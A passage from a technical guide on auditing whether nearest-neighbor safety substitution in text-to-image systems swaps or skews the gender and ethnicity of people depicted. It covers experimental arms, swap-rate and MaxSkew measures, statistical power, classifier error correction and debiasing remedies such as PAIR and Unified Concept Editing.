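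These counts don't show what replaced the nude women. The new pictures could show the same women with clothes on, men, or no people at all, and the count of exposed female parts would fall equally in each case. Clothing the women would be close to a minimal edit, while replacing them with men would be an identity swap. To tell which happened, an auditor must count all the women and men in the pictures before and after erasure, clothed or not.

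At least one method may damage how the generator draws the human body. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that SalUn, which learns from unsafe pictures, came to associate the entire human body with nudity. Methods that learned from safe pictures avoided this. Safe-CLIP and its successors train on both safe and unsafe pictures, so we can't predict from this finding how they would behave.

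### How close the evidence comes to a direct test

A direct test would give unsafe requests to a nearest-neighbor method and count who appears in the resulting pictures. It would then compare those counts with a baseline, such as pictures from minimal edits of the same requests. No known study has done this. The table lists the existing evidence, starting with the closest to such a test.

| Evidence | Are the requests unsafe? | Does a nearest neighbor determine the result? | Does it measure who appears? |
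|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with CLIP for people in various occupations | No | Yes | Yes, by gender |
| Body parts that remain after erasing nudity | Yes | No | Only nude body parts, by sex |
| EMMA's everyday prompts after erasure | No | No | Indirectly, through similarity between pictures |
| Pictures from original and rewritten prompts | No | No | No, but it measures cultural details |
| Audits of unedited generators, encoders and pools | Mostly no | In some encoder tests | Yes, but without a safety method |
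| SEE and EraseBench | In a few cases | No | No |

The searches by Chowdhury and colleagues come first because they use the same selection rule as a search engine that substitutes safe content for unsafe content. The main difference is that their requests were not unsafe. The searches are less direct evidence about image generators, because the encoder learns from the matches and the generator then makes a new picture.

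The counts of nude body parts use finished pictures generated from unsafe prompts, but they cover only a fraction of the people shown. EMMA covers everyone in the picture but uses harmless prompts, as did OpenAI's test of a generator trained on filtered data. The experiment on rewritten prompts has the best design, since it isolates the effect of the replacement, but it is less relevant here because it concerns neither safety nor the identity of the people shown.

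The audits of generators, encoders and pools rank low because each covers only one part of the system. They are still the strongest evidence that the parts are skewed, and there are far more of them, but they don't measure how the skews combine. If a method's replacements are skewed toward men, GPT Image 1.5 might increase that skew when the caption uses "a person", while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image might reverse it.

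If Yousaf and colleagues kept the pictures from their safety tests of SafeR-CLIP and the original encoder, labeling the people in both sets would give the first direct measurement of who appears when SafeR-CLIP replaces unsafe content.

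## Running the audit

An auditor has little earlier work to copy when testing who appears in the whole system's response to an unsafe request. Wei and colleagues compared how 19 other papers on concept erasure evaluated their methods, and only one had measured gender or ethnic bias.

The audit takes the least compute when done in two rounds. In the first, the auditor records which safe item replaces each request and who appears in that item, without generating any pictures. In the second, the auditor generates pictures and counts the people in them.

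### Requests with and without an identity

The audit needs some unsafe requests that state the person's identity and others that don't. An easy way to get both is to write the requests with identity words, then delete those words. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) did this for harmless searches, reducing a template for a construction worker of a given race and gender to "A construction worker". An auditor could do the same for unsafe scenes such as "a construction worker threatening someone with a hammer". Fifty scenes, each with one version without identity words and eight with them (four ethnic groups times two genders), give 450 requests.

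The scenes should include both crime and nudity, with separate results for each, because their opposite gender associations could cancel in an average.

The choice of neutral wording can also change the gender balance of the images. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 faces from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 18.6% of the faces for "an individual" and 54.8% for "a person". An auditor should use several neutral wordings and record the results for each.

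### A baseline without harmful pictures

For every request, the auditor writes a minimal edit and sends it to the unmodified generator. For example, "A male nurse threatening a patient with a knife" becomes "a male nurse with a patient". The resulting pictures show who would have appeared if the system had removed only the unsafe element.

Sending the unsafe request itself to the unmodified generator would produce violent and sexual pictures, some of them illegal to make, and would distort the comparison. If "a nude person" mostly gives women in the unmodified generator, a safety method that shows equal numbers of women and men would seem to be erasing women.

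Das, Singh and colleagues (2025) set a similar standard, which they call fidelity, in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* By this standard, a good method replaces the unacceptable concept and preserves everything else in the request. They point out that blacking out a picture removes the concept completely but has no fidelity.

To save some writing, the auditor can use the safe captions in NSFWCaps as minimal edits of the unsafe ones, though many would need identity words added. New edits should not add details the user never asked for. For example, changing "a nude woman on a bed" to "a woman in an evening dress on a bed" may change who the generator draws.

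This baseline measures what the safety method changes, not whether the original mix of people was acceptable.

### The arms of the experiment

Each request then goes through several versions of the replacement step, called arms, while the generator and its settings stay the same. The examples in the table are invented.

| Arm | What replaces the request | Example for the nurse with a knife |
|---|---|---|
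| Baseline | A minimal edit | A male nurse with a patient |
| Random candidate | A safe caption drawn at random | A woman feeding a giraffe |
| Fixed pair | The safe caption paired with the request in advance | A man on a snowboard |
| Nearest neighbor | The safe caption with the highest cosine similarity | A female nurse beside a bed |
| Nearest neighbor, identity held constant | The closest caption when identity words don't count | A male nurse beside a bed |

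The random arm shows what the pool and the generator produce when similarity does not affect the selection. The auditor should draw only from captions that mention people, because otherwise many of the pictures will show animals or furniture. The fixed-pair arm needs either pairs from a dataset such as ViSU or, for a new request, a pair that the auditor writes before seeing any results.

For the last arm, the auditor removes identity words from the request and all the candidates before ranking the candidates. "A male nurse" and "a female nurse" both become "a nurse". The auditor then inserts the requested identity into the top-ranked caption. If the request named no identity, the caption stays neutral and the generator determines who appears, as it does in the baseline.

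Comparing the last two arms isolates the effect of the encoder's associations only if the pool contains every scene with every identity. Otherwise, the nearest-neighbor arm might return a female nurse because the pool has no male one. The auditor can fill the gaps by adding the missing versions of each caption, such as "a male nurse beside a bed" where the pool has only "a female nurse beside a bed." With this completed pool, any skew toward one version comes from the encoder. Running the nearest-neighbor arm again with the real pool then shows how much the gaps add.

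Some of the association will remain in the last arm because words like "kitchen" or "beard" still hint at gender after "man" and "woman" are removed. The comparison therefore probably gives a low estimate.

The auditor also has to decide which attributes count as identity. Das and colleagues used an image editor to replace male celebrities with "random man" and female ones with "random woman". These descriptions specify gender but leave ethnicity and age to the editor.

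### When the encoder has learned the substitution

These arms work for a system like SPOT, where the auditor can swap one replacement text for another. SafeR-CLIP has no replacement step when a request arrives, so each arm has to be a separate encoder, trained on the same unsafe captions with the same losses but a different rule for choosing the target. Yousaf and colleagues used a single random seed for all their training runs, but an auditor should train each encoder with several seeds, because two runs with identical targets can differ by chance.

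The audit also needs a control encoder fine-tuned without redirection. Yousaf and colleagues made one by fine-tuning CLIP on only the safe half of ViSU with the preservation losses. Its zero-shot accuracy was 67.3%, about halfway between the original CLIP's and SafeR-CLIP's, so about half of SafeR-CLIP's accuracy loss occurs even without redirection. Similarly, fine-tuning on COCO may itself pull "a person" toward the people in COCO's photographs, and an auditor who compared SafeR-CLIP only with the original CLIP would attribute that shift to the substitution.

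A general loss of detail can also look like an identity swap. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues tested how well pictures follow harmless prompts, and SafeR-CLIP's encoder scored 60.7, about 16 points below the original encoder. An encoder that loses colors and activities will probably lose some identities too. The auditor should therefore run the minimal edits through the retrained encoder as well. If the pictures show the wrong person for 15% of the minimal edits and 16% of the unsafe requests, redirection explains very little of the error.

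The retrained encoders receive the unsafe requests directly, so these arms will inevitably produce some harmful pictures. Discarding those pictures without a record would bias the count. For example, if most of them show nude women, the measured share of women would fall.

An auditor who can't train encoders can still run every arm on the captions in the first round, then compare the finished encoder with the original.

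### Swaps and shares

For requests that state an identity, the main measure is the identity-swap rate:

swap rate = pictures that show a different identity from the one requested / pictures that show a person whose identity is clear

A table of requested against received identity contains more information than the rate alone. Here is an invented one for 400 requests:

| Requested | Received a woman | Received a man | No person, or unclear |
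|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 150 | 30 | 20 |
| Man | 12 | 178 | 10 |

The overall swap rate is 42 out of 370, or 11%, but it is 17% for requests for women and 6% for requests for men. Women also disappear from the picture twice as often as men.

Some of these swaps are unrelated to the safety method, because generators sometimes fail to follow prompts and classifiers sometimes mislabel faces. If the baseline pictures have swap rates of 5% for women and 4% for men, the excess over baseline is about 12 percentage points for women and 2 for men.

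For requests that don't specify identity, the auditor compares each group's share of the people pictured with its share in the baseline. Group shares can't replace the swap rate, because swaps in opposite directions cancel out. If 30 requests for women produced men and 30 requests for men produced women, each group's share would stay at 50% even though 60 requests produced the wrong picture.

Scores for the overall similarity between a picture and its prompt can't replace counting people. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues found that a standard CLIP-based score for DES stayed close to 0.30 in every category of prompt, even food, where DES dropped about 13 points on the detailed test.

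### MaxSkew@K for image search

A search engine returns a ranked list, and the usual measure of its balance comes from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's search for job candidates:

Skew_a@K = ln(share of group a in the top K results / desired share of group a)

MaxSkew@K = the largest Skew_a@K over all groups

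In the paper's example, the qualified candidates are 40% men and 60% women, and the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The skew is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 for women. (The paper gives −0.3 for men, which is the base-10 logarithm.) MaxSkew@100 is the largest of these, 0.29. Because it measures only the largest advantage, an auditor should also report the smallest skew, here −0.69, to show how much the most disadvantaged group loses.

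Papers use the name for different measures. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the largest absolute value, which would turn 0.29 into 0.69 in this example. Papers also differ on the desired share. The 2025 paper uses each group's share of the dataset, while *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) gives 50% as a possible target for a search about people with mathematics degrees. If the pool and the results are both 60% men, the skew for men is zero against the pool and 0.18 against an even split. An audit of what a substitution method changes should use the share in the baseline as the desired share. For a search engine, the baseline is the set of results that the unmodified encoder returns for the minimal edits.

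*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) calculates the largest skew for each query, then averages across queries. The order matters because combining the results first can hide opposite skews. If a search for nurses returns 80% women and one for engineers returns 80% men, the combined results are half women and half men, but each search has a MaxSkew of 0.47 against an even split.

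MaxSkew is unreliable when K is small. Even if an engine drew ten people at random from a balanced pool, MaxSkew@10 would average about 0.21, because few draws split exactly five to five. A system that returns a single picture has K = 1, so its MaxSkew is always 0.69, whoever the picture shows. For such a system, the auditor should combine the top results of many similar requests before calculating MaxSkew. For a search engine, K can be the number of pictures on the first page.

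Checking one attribute at a time can also miss a gap. A page with 50 white women and 50 Black men is balanced by gender and by race, yet it has no Black women. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* therefore calculates the skew for pairs of attributes.

### How many pictures are enough

Suppose the auditor generates 400 independent pictures per arm from open requests. A classifier reads 45% of the people in the baseline as women, and 33% of those in the nearest-neighbor arm. The standard error of the 12-point difference is

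√(0.45 × 0.55/400 + 0.33 × 0.67/400) = 0.034

The 95% interval for a 12-point drop extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 5 to 19 points. With 100 pictures per arm, the standard error doubles and the interval runs from about −1 to 25 points, which includes zero, so the same drop could be due to chance.

"Independent" is a strong condition. Pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 20 prompts with 20 pictures each carry less information than 400 prompts with one picture each. If the correlation between pictures from the same prompt is 0.1, the 400 pictures are worth only

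400 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 138

independent ones. When the budget is fixed, more prompts are usually a better purchase than more pictures per prompt.

A paired analysis is better when each picture in one arm has a natural partner in the other, such as one made from the same request and random seed. The seed sets the generator's starting noise. Teo and colleagues show ten pairs of faces, with each pair made from the same seed but with "one person" in one prompt and "a person" in the other. In some pairs, the gender changed while the pose stayed the same.

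What counts then is how many pairs changed. Suppose 60 of the 400 pairs went from a woman to a man and 12 went from a man to a woman. The net change is 48 pairs, again 12 points, but the standard error is now

√(60 + 12 − 48²/400) / 400 = 0.020

and the interval narrows to about 8 to 16 points. The gain depends on the partners being alike. A nearest-neighbor caption can change the whole scene, and after that a shared seed may have little effect. Pairing by request costs nothing, though, and it suits the first round especially well, because each request has exactly one match under each nearest-neighbor rule. If a request has several pictures, the auditor should calculate one difference per request and treat the requests as the sample.

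### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Counting thousands of faces usually requires a classifier, and its errors distort the shares. Teo and colleagues proposed a correction, which for the share of women is

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of women that the classifier recognizes, and the false-positive rate is the share of men that it reads as women. If these are 85% and 5%, the two arms become

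(0.45 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.50

(0.33 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.35

The corrected drop is 15 points instead of 12. Its interval widens to about 7–23 points, even if the error rates are known exactly.

Small classifier errors can skew an audit more than one might expect. Teo and colleagues tested a gender classifier, with an average accuracy of about 97%, on faces from another generator. People had labeled 64.2% of the faces as women. The classifier labeled 61.0% as women, and the correction raised that estimate to 63.8%. The researchers averaged over batches of 400 pictures, which they found to be a good compromise between computation and accuracy.

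The formula assumes that the classifier makes the same errors in both arms. Suppose women make up half the people in each, but the safety method changes clothing or picture quality, and the classifier then recognizes only 61% of the women instead of 85%. The observed share would fall from 45% to 33% with no change in who appears. The auditor should therefore have people label a random sample from every arm and calculate the error rates separately.

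An audit needs to measure the accuracy of its gender and ethnicity classifiers for each group as well as overall, because error rates can differ between groups. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a set of classifiers that judged the attractiveness of generated faces was wrong for 23% of the female faces and 9% of the male ones.

The choice of classifier also affects the results. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 faces generated from prompts that specified race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace and CLIP were right about race 95 to 96% of the time and about gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace was right 88% of the time about race and 93% about gender. These figures may overstate accuracy in an audit, because a face is likely to look more typical of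 its group when the prompt names that group than when it doesn't. Because CLIP's own associations are under investigation, an auditor should prefer a classifier that doesn't depend on it.

### Checking the geometry of the encoder

Auditors can quickly check a retrained text encoder without using images. In July 2026, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues proposed two measures of how much safety training disturbs the embeddings of harmless prompts.

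Embedding spread is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean, with every embedding scaled to length 1:

S = average of |z_i − z̄|²

If the ratio of the spread after training to the spread before is below 1, the prompts have moved closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Neighbor overlap compares a prompt's closest neighbors before and after training:

J = number of neighbors in both lists / number of neighbors in either list

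If three of five neighbors stay the same, J is 3/7, or 0.43.

For DES, the overall spread ratio was 0.80 and the overlap was 0.52. The team then compared categories of prompts, such as food and materials. Categories whose spread shrank more also lost more accuracy in the pictures, with a correlation of −0.86 between the spread ratio and the loss. The correlation between neighbor overlap and the loss was −0.90. Food, which had the 13-point drop, had a spread ratio of just 0.68.

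Both correlations come from one method, and the benchmark has only 11 categories. With so few points, a correlation of −0.86 is compatible with a true value from about −0.54 to −0.96.

An auditor could calculate both measures separately for each social group. This would extend the published work, which doesn't divide the prompts this way. If each group has the same number of prompts, the total spread is the average spread within groups plus the spread between the groups' means. In an invented example, training leaves the spread within groups at 0.30 but reduces the spread between them from 0.10 to 0.02. The total falls from 0.40 to 0.32, a ratio of 0.80, the same as for DES. But here the whole loss is in the differences between groups, so the encoder has become worse at distinguishing, for example, a Nigerian grandmother from a Norwegian one.

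To compare neighbor overlap (J) across groups, the auditor would use matched prompts that differ only in the group named. If J is 0.6 for prompts about Norwegians and 0.3 for prompts about Nigerians, training has changed the neighbors of the prompts about Nigerians more. It also helps to count how many of each prompt's neighbors name the same group as the prompt, before and after training.

Nobody has tested whether either measure predicts identity swaps, and both would miss some. For example, if training made "man" and "woman" trade places throughout the space, the spread and the neighbor lists could stay almost the same while the generator drew the wrong gender every time. A bad result is a reason to look at pictures of that group first, but the encoder may still cause swaps even if the result is good.

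### Reading identity from a picture

A generated person has no gender identity or ancestry, so an audit can only measure how people perceive the picture. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) argues that predicting gender always reinforces the idea that others can determine it from appearance, which harms transgender and nonbinary people. It also argues that perceived gender can be a valid way to measure bias against women, because much of that bias is a response to appearance.

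A classifier with only the categories "man" and "woman" can't detect that a method has removed nonbinary people, since it assigns everyone to one or the other. For requests that name a transgender or nonbinary person, the auditor needs human judgments.

Dong and Wang recommend reporting totals instead of labels for individual pictures, and averaging the classifier's continuous scores. If the classifier gives each of 100 faces a 60% chance of being a woman's, hard labels would count 100 women and the average would count 60. Averaging is more accurate only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that people perceive about 60% of the faces with a score of 60% as women. An auditor who averages the scores should check the calibration on the hand-labeled sample and leave out the correction for hard labels.

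Their analysis concerns gender, and ethnicity is even harder to audit. Nationality and religion often have no visible sign. A picture can show an elderly Black woman, but only clothing or surroundings could mark her as Nigerian. A test that requires visible proof will reward stereotypes, because a generator that puts every Muslim woman in a headscarf would get a perfect score.

Dong and Wang suggest choosing annotators whose perceptions fit the question, such as recruiters for a study of hiring. For this audit, that means including people from the groups named in the requests. They can judge whether a person could plausibly be Nigerian, whether the scene is a caricature, and whether it contains errors that outsiders would miss. Annotators should be able to answer "can't tell", and they shouldn't know which arm a picture came from. If annotators inside and outside the group disagree, the auditor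 should report both answers, because a majority vote would hide the smaller group's view.

Automated tools can suggest biases that nobody thought to test for. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes one called TIBET, which uses a vision model to extract the elements of each generated picture and scores how strongly they are associated with particular concepts. Another method in the survey detects items such as trousers and compares how often they appear when the prompt names a gender and when it doesn't, so it doesn't need to classify gender.

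A search through many attributes will also turn up differences by chance. Among 100 attributes with no real difference, about five will show a statistically significant one at the 5% level. An auditor should use the search to choose which attributes to test, then test them with new prompts.

### What to disclose

There seems to be no reporting standard for audits of this kind. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of gender in 8,100 generated pictures, is a good example of candor. One author checked the classifier on 50 of the pictures and agreed with it on 48, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The paper reports both counts and acknowledges that the sample is small and that a single reviewer can't show how far reviewers would agree. It also marks the 16 of its 80 combinations of occupation and model that are too close to an even split to call.

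An audit of a substitution method should publish at least:

- the exact versions of the encoder, generator, filter and pool, and any candidates that the system excludes
- all the requests and minimal edits, with the rules for writing them
- the number of pictures per arm, and how many had no person, an unclear person or unsafe content
- the full table of requested against received identity, with results for each prompt and intervals that allow for repeated prompts
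- the classifier's error rates by group and by arm, along with the uncorrected shares
- how the auditor recruited the annotators, which groups they belong to, and how often they disagreed
- which comparisons the auditor planned before seeing the results

The auditor may need to restrict access to the unsafe requests, since a working list would also help someone trying to get past the filter. The auditor can still publish the minimal edits and the replacements, which are harmless and show most of what changed.

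## Reducing the bias and what each repair costs

An engineer whose audit finds identity swaps or skewed shares can change the replacement, the search, the embeddings or the generator. The replacement is a sensible place to start, because a minimal edit avoids the search that causes the swaps.

### Edit the request and keep the scene

If a system rewrites "a Nigerian grandmother aiming a rifle" as "a Nigerian grandmother", it doesn't have to pick a replacement from other captions. SPOT already instructs its language model to rewrite requests this way, but the instructions don't guarantee that it will. An engineer can add a check that rejects any rewrite that adds, drops or changes an identity word. The check needs at most one more call to a language model, but it doesn't correct the generator's defaults when the request names no identity.

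Methods that learn the substitution in training need minimal edits as training pairs. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, built such pairs from pictures. They generated nude images with Stable Diffusion and kept those in which a classifier confirmed nudity. An image editor then added clothes while leaving the person and background alone, and the team discarded pairs whose structure differed too much. Their method, PAIR, trains the generator to respond to the unsafe prompt with

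target = safe + η · (safe − unsafe)

where "safe" and "unsafe" are the original generator's responses to the two halves of a pair, and η sets how hard to push away from the unsafe one. The older method ESD uses the same formula with blank text in place of the safe half.

The unedited generator produced nudity for 51.0% of the test prompts. PAIR reduced this to 2.7%, compared with 8.0% for both ESD and Adaptive Guided Erasure. The evidence that PAIR preserves the rest of the picture is weaker. On a 100-point measure of how closely a picture's structure matches the original generator's, PAIR scored 75.1 and ESD 74.6. But a method can also score higher by changing the picture less. When the team replaced all the training pairs with faulty ones, the score rose to 78.1 while nudity rose to 11.3%. More convincingly, people comparing four methods chose PAIR's picture 49.2% of the time.

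None of these tests measures which demographic groups appear in the generated images. Kim and colleagues list "potential biases in editor-generated safe anchors" among the questions they leave open. For example, if the editor lightens a woman's skin when it adds clothing, the generator learns both changes.

Image editors can lighten skin or change a person's perceived race without being asked to. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open editors on 84 portraits, balanced across seven ethnic groups, two genders and six age groups. The 20 instructions asked for changes such as making the person look like a doctor or adding a wheelchair, and none mentioned race or skin. Two AI models scored the 5,040 results. Skin became lighter in 62 to 71% of them, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian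 portraits and 44% for White portraits. Perceived race changed in 14% of the edits to Indian portraits and 1% of those to White portraits.

Human raters checked 500 of the pictures and found much less lightening than the models measured, but they also found a significant difference between groups. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) helps locate the problem. Most of the editors it tested carried out the requested edit about equally well regardless of the person's gender or skin tone. But they made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and usually to older faces, and checking only that the person is clothed would miss these changes.

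Seo and colleagues also tried a remedy, adding a description of the person's skin tone, hair and facial features to each instruction without naming an ethnic group. On a scale from 1 (no change of race) to 5, the score for one editor fell by 1.48 for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for White ones. The sizes of these drops are doubtful. Across the seven groups they average 0.87, but the editor's overall score started at 1.62, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62. The direction is still plausible, and the remedy is easy to test.

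Another option is to edit a smaller part of the picture. Das and colleagues built AntiMirror, a tool that disguises celebrities by altering only the face, and compared it with an editor that redraws the whole image. The whole-image editor changed Joe Biden's background, hairstyle and tie, and turned Taylor Swift into a cartoon. AntiMirror changed less of every picture, though a classifier still recognized Angelina Jolie in 23% of her edited pictures. So far the tool works only for celebrity faces. It alters the nose, lips, eyes and bone structure, which also affect how people perceive ethnicity, so it would need its own audit for bias.

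To edit a finished picture, the system must first generate the unsafe version, which takes extra computing and may be unlawful for some content. PAIR generates its unsafe pictures only once, before training. Its 1,000 pairs are also few enough for people to check each one for a changed face or skin tone, and even 100 pairs reduced nudity to 6.7%.

### Match within the stated identity

A system that has to retrieve existing items, such as an image search engine, can restrict the search to candidates that fit the identity in the request:

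j* = argmax of s_ij over candidates j with g(j) = g(i)

Here s_ij is the similarity of request i to candidate j, and g is the set of identity attributes stated in the request. For "a male nurse covered in blood", the engine ranks only pictures of men. No known published study tests this rule on a safety method, so its merits have to be inferred from its parts.

The rule prevents a swap as long as the labels are right. It also helps against hubs, because a picture of a Nigerian grandmother that is never the closest match in the whole pool can still be the closest among pictures of Nigerian grandmothers.

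The drawback of restricting the search is a worse match for the scene. In the earlier example, the only man in the pool was in a largely off-topic scene and scored 0.723, while the female nurse scored 0.857. The restricted search returns the man, so the user gets the right gender but not the hospital. An engineer can set a minimum similarity, such as 0.80, below which the system falls back on a minimal edit or refuses.

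In SafeR-CLIP, the more distant targets would probably also reduce general accuracy somewhat. If the restricted matches are closer than the fixed pairs, the drop should be smaller than the roughly two points lost by going back to those pairs.

Getting the labels is harder because COCO's captions almost never mention ethnicity. A filter that relies on captions would find practically no candidates for a Nigerian grandmother, so the operator would have to label the photographs. The system also has to recognize the identity in the request, which is easy for "grandmother" and harder when the only clue is a name or a headscarf.

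Filling gaps in the pool is easy for text, because a language model can write the missing captions. Two hundred common scenes with eight identities each would need 1,600 captions. Photographs are harder to add. Generating or editing them is a shortcut, but it brings back the generator's defaults and the lightened skin. Real photographs from the missing places and groups avoid this, but someone has to find them, license them and check that they are safe.

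The rule also does not help when a request names no identity. The system could first draw an identity at random and then search for the nearest safe neighbor within that identity, but someone has to choose how often to draw each one.

### Draw at random from the close candidates

Choosing at random among the close candidates avoids the 100% skew that can come from always choosing the closest. Har-Peled and Mahabadi (2019), in *Near Neighbor*, defined a fair version of the search in which each of the n candidates within a chosen distance r of the request has a 1/n chance of being selected. They argue that a random nearby item can be better than the nearest one when the input is noisy, since the nearest may be an unrepresentative outlier.

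Standard fast search doesn't have this property. It uses random functions to sort items into buckets so that similar items often share one, then looks only in the buckets that match the request. Closer items turn up in more of those buckets, so a random pick from a random bucket favors them. Har-Peled and Mahabadi correct for this in four steps:

1. Pick one of the matching buckets, with larger buckets proportionally more likely.
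2. Pick a random item from it.
3. Count the number d of matching buckets that contain the item.
4. Return the item with probability 1/d, and otherwise start again.

An item in four buckets comes up four times as often as an item in one, but the procedure keeps it only a quarter of the time, so both have the same chance of being selected. Faster variants estimate the number of buckets containing an item instead of counting them.

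The search slows down when many items lie just outside the chosen distance. A faster version also accepts some of those items. *Fair Near Neighbor Search* (2019) calls this "a relatively weak notion of fairness", because two items at the same distance can have very different chances of being picked. SafeR-CLIP doesn't need this shortcut because it already compares every unsafe caption with every safe one before training. It could list all the close candidates and pick one with almost no extra computation.

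*Sampling a Near Neighbor in High Dimensions* (Aumüller, Har-Peled and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between two ways to randomize, and the difference matters for replacements. A system can randomize once, when it builds its index, and then return the same item every time someone repeats a request, or it can make a fresh draw each time. If it randomizes only once, everyone who asks for "a nurse covered in blood" still sees the same nurse.

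This kind of fairness applies to individual items, not to groups. If 80 of the close captions are about women and 20 about men, 80% of the draws show women. The result also depends heavily on the chosen cutoff. In the earlier nurse example, the female nurse scored 0.995 and the male nurse 0.857, so each appears half the time with a cutoff of 0.85, but the woman appears every time with a cutoff of 0.90. Aumüller and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to set this cutoff. They also assume that measured distances reflect real similarity, but CLIP's associations give reason to doubt this.

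Random draws can even make identity swaps more common. If the user asks for "a male nurse covered in blood", choosing the closest safe neighbor always gives a man. The female nurse scores 0.857, so a fair draw among candidates above a cutoff of 0.85 gives a woman half the time. An engineer should therefore restrict the search to the stated identity before drawing at random.

SafeR-CLIP's redirection was weaker with several neighbors, but this result has little bearing on choosing randomly among neighbors in a system that replaces each request as it arrives. Yousaf and colleagues averaged the neighbors into one blended target, while a random draw picks a single real caption.

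When training an encoder, drawing random targets can have much the same effect as averaging them. One of SafeR-CLIP's losses is minus the cosine similarity between an unsafe caption and its target. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, this similarity is a sum of products, so the average loss over random targets equals the loss for their average. If training draws a new target on every pass, this loss pulls the caption in the same direction as averaging would, and redirection may weaken in the same way. Drawing once before training avoids this for individual captions, although the encoder will still tend to average over captions it can't tell apart.

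### Remove the association from the embeddings

Engineers can also try to take gender out of the similarity score. The classic method, projection, starts by estimating a gender direction g of length 1, for example from the differences between "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he". It then subtracts from each embedding v the part that lies along g:

v′ = v − (v · g) g

Projection changes the nurse request from (0.9, 0.2, 0) to (0.9, 0, 0) by setting the second number, which measures gender, to zero. The male and female nurses are then equally close to the request. Projection takes almost no computing and needs no retraining.

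Projection also moves "A male nurse covered in blood" from (0.9, −0.2, 0) to the same point, (0.9, 0, 0), so the system can no longer distinguish the two requests. Projection therefore suits only requests that don't specify gender, unless a separate identity filter handles the others.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that words with the same gender association still clustered together after word embeddings were debiased. "Nurse" may no longer lie closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains near other words that people associate with women. The association was spread over the whole embedding, so removing the gender direction removed only its most visible part.

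With nearest-neighbor replacement, even a small remainder of bias can determine which replacement is chosen. Suppose the third number measures gentle, caring language, which captions about women contain slightly more often. The request is at (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), the female nurse at (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) and the male nurse at (0.9, −0.3, −0.1). Projection sets the second number to 0, which puts the request and the female nurse at the same point, (0.9, 0, 0.1), with a similarity of 1. The male nurse, now at (0.9, 0, −0.1), has a similarity of 0.976 to the request. The system still picks the woman every time, but a test that measures only the gender direction shows no bias.

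Newer methods for CLIP try to remove more of the association. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* proposes removing several directions together instead of a few individual numbers. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* learns a short sequence of extra embeddings to place before each text query. Any of these methods could leave the same small remainder of the association, so an engineer should judge them by recomputing the replacements.

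Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, tested how Debias-VL, which projects biased directions out of the text embedding, affects Stable Diffusion's pictures of 35 occupations. They scored each occupation's gender imbalance from 0 (an even split between women and men) to 1 (only one gender). The average fell only from 0.67 to 0.55, and the score for "analyst" rose from 0.58 to 0.71.

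Another option is to switch to a less biased encoder. When Yousaf and colleagues applied SafeR-CLIP to Google's SigLIP, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 76.6%, about half the loss they saw with CLIP, and 72.1% of unsafe captions in NSFWCaps retrieved their safe image. SafeR-CLIP has not been tested with the less biased SigLIP 2. A generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't take a different text encoder without further changes, because it was trained on CLIP's embeddings. An engineer could still use the other encoder just to choose matches, which lowered accuracy by about one point in the test with JINA-CLIP.

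### Erase and balance in one edit

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the generator. It edits the matrices that turn the prompt's embedding into the keys and values of cross-attention. The new matrix W makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ |W c_i − v_i|² over concepts to edit + Σ |W c_j − W₀ c_j|² over concepts to preserve

where W₀ is the old matrix, each c is a concept's embedding, and v_i is the output that the engineer wants for concept i. To remove nudity, v_i is the old output for blank text. To balance "doctor", it is

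v = W₀ (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the embeddings of "male" and "female", and the α values set how far to push toward each. A formula gives the best W directly, in less than a minute.

Finding the right α values takes longer. The program generates test pictures, uses CLIP to count the women and men, adjusts the values and edits again. Once an occupation is within five percentage points of the desired share, the program adds it to the list of concepts to preserve, so that editing the next occupation doesn't undo the correction. An earlier editing method, TIME, has no such list, so editing doctors could also change teachers. In the table, 0 again means an even split.

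| Occupation | Original generator | Debias-VL | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Average of 35 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

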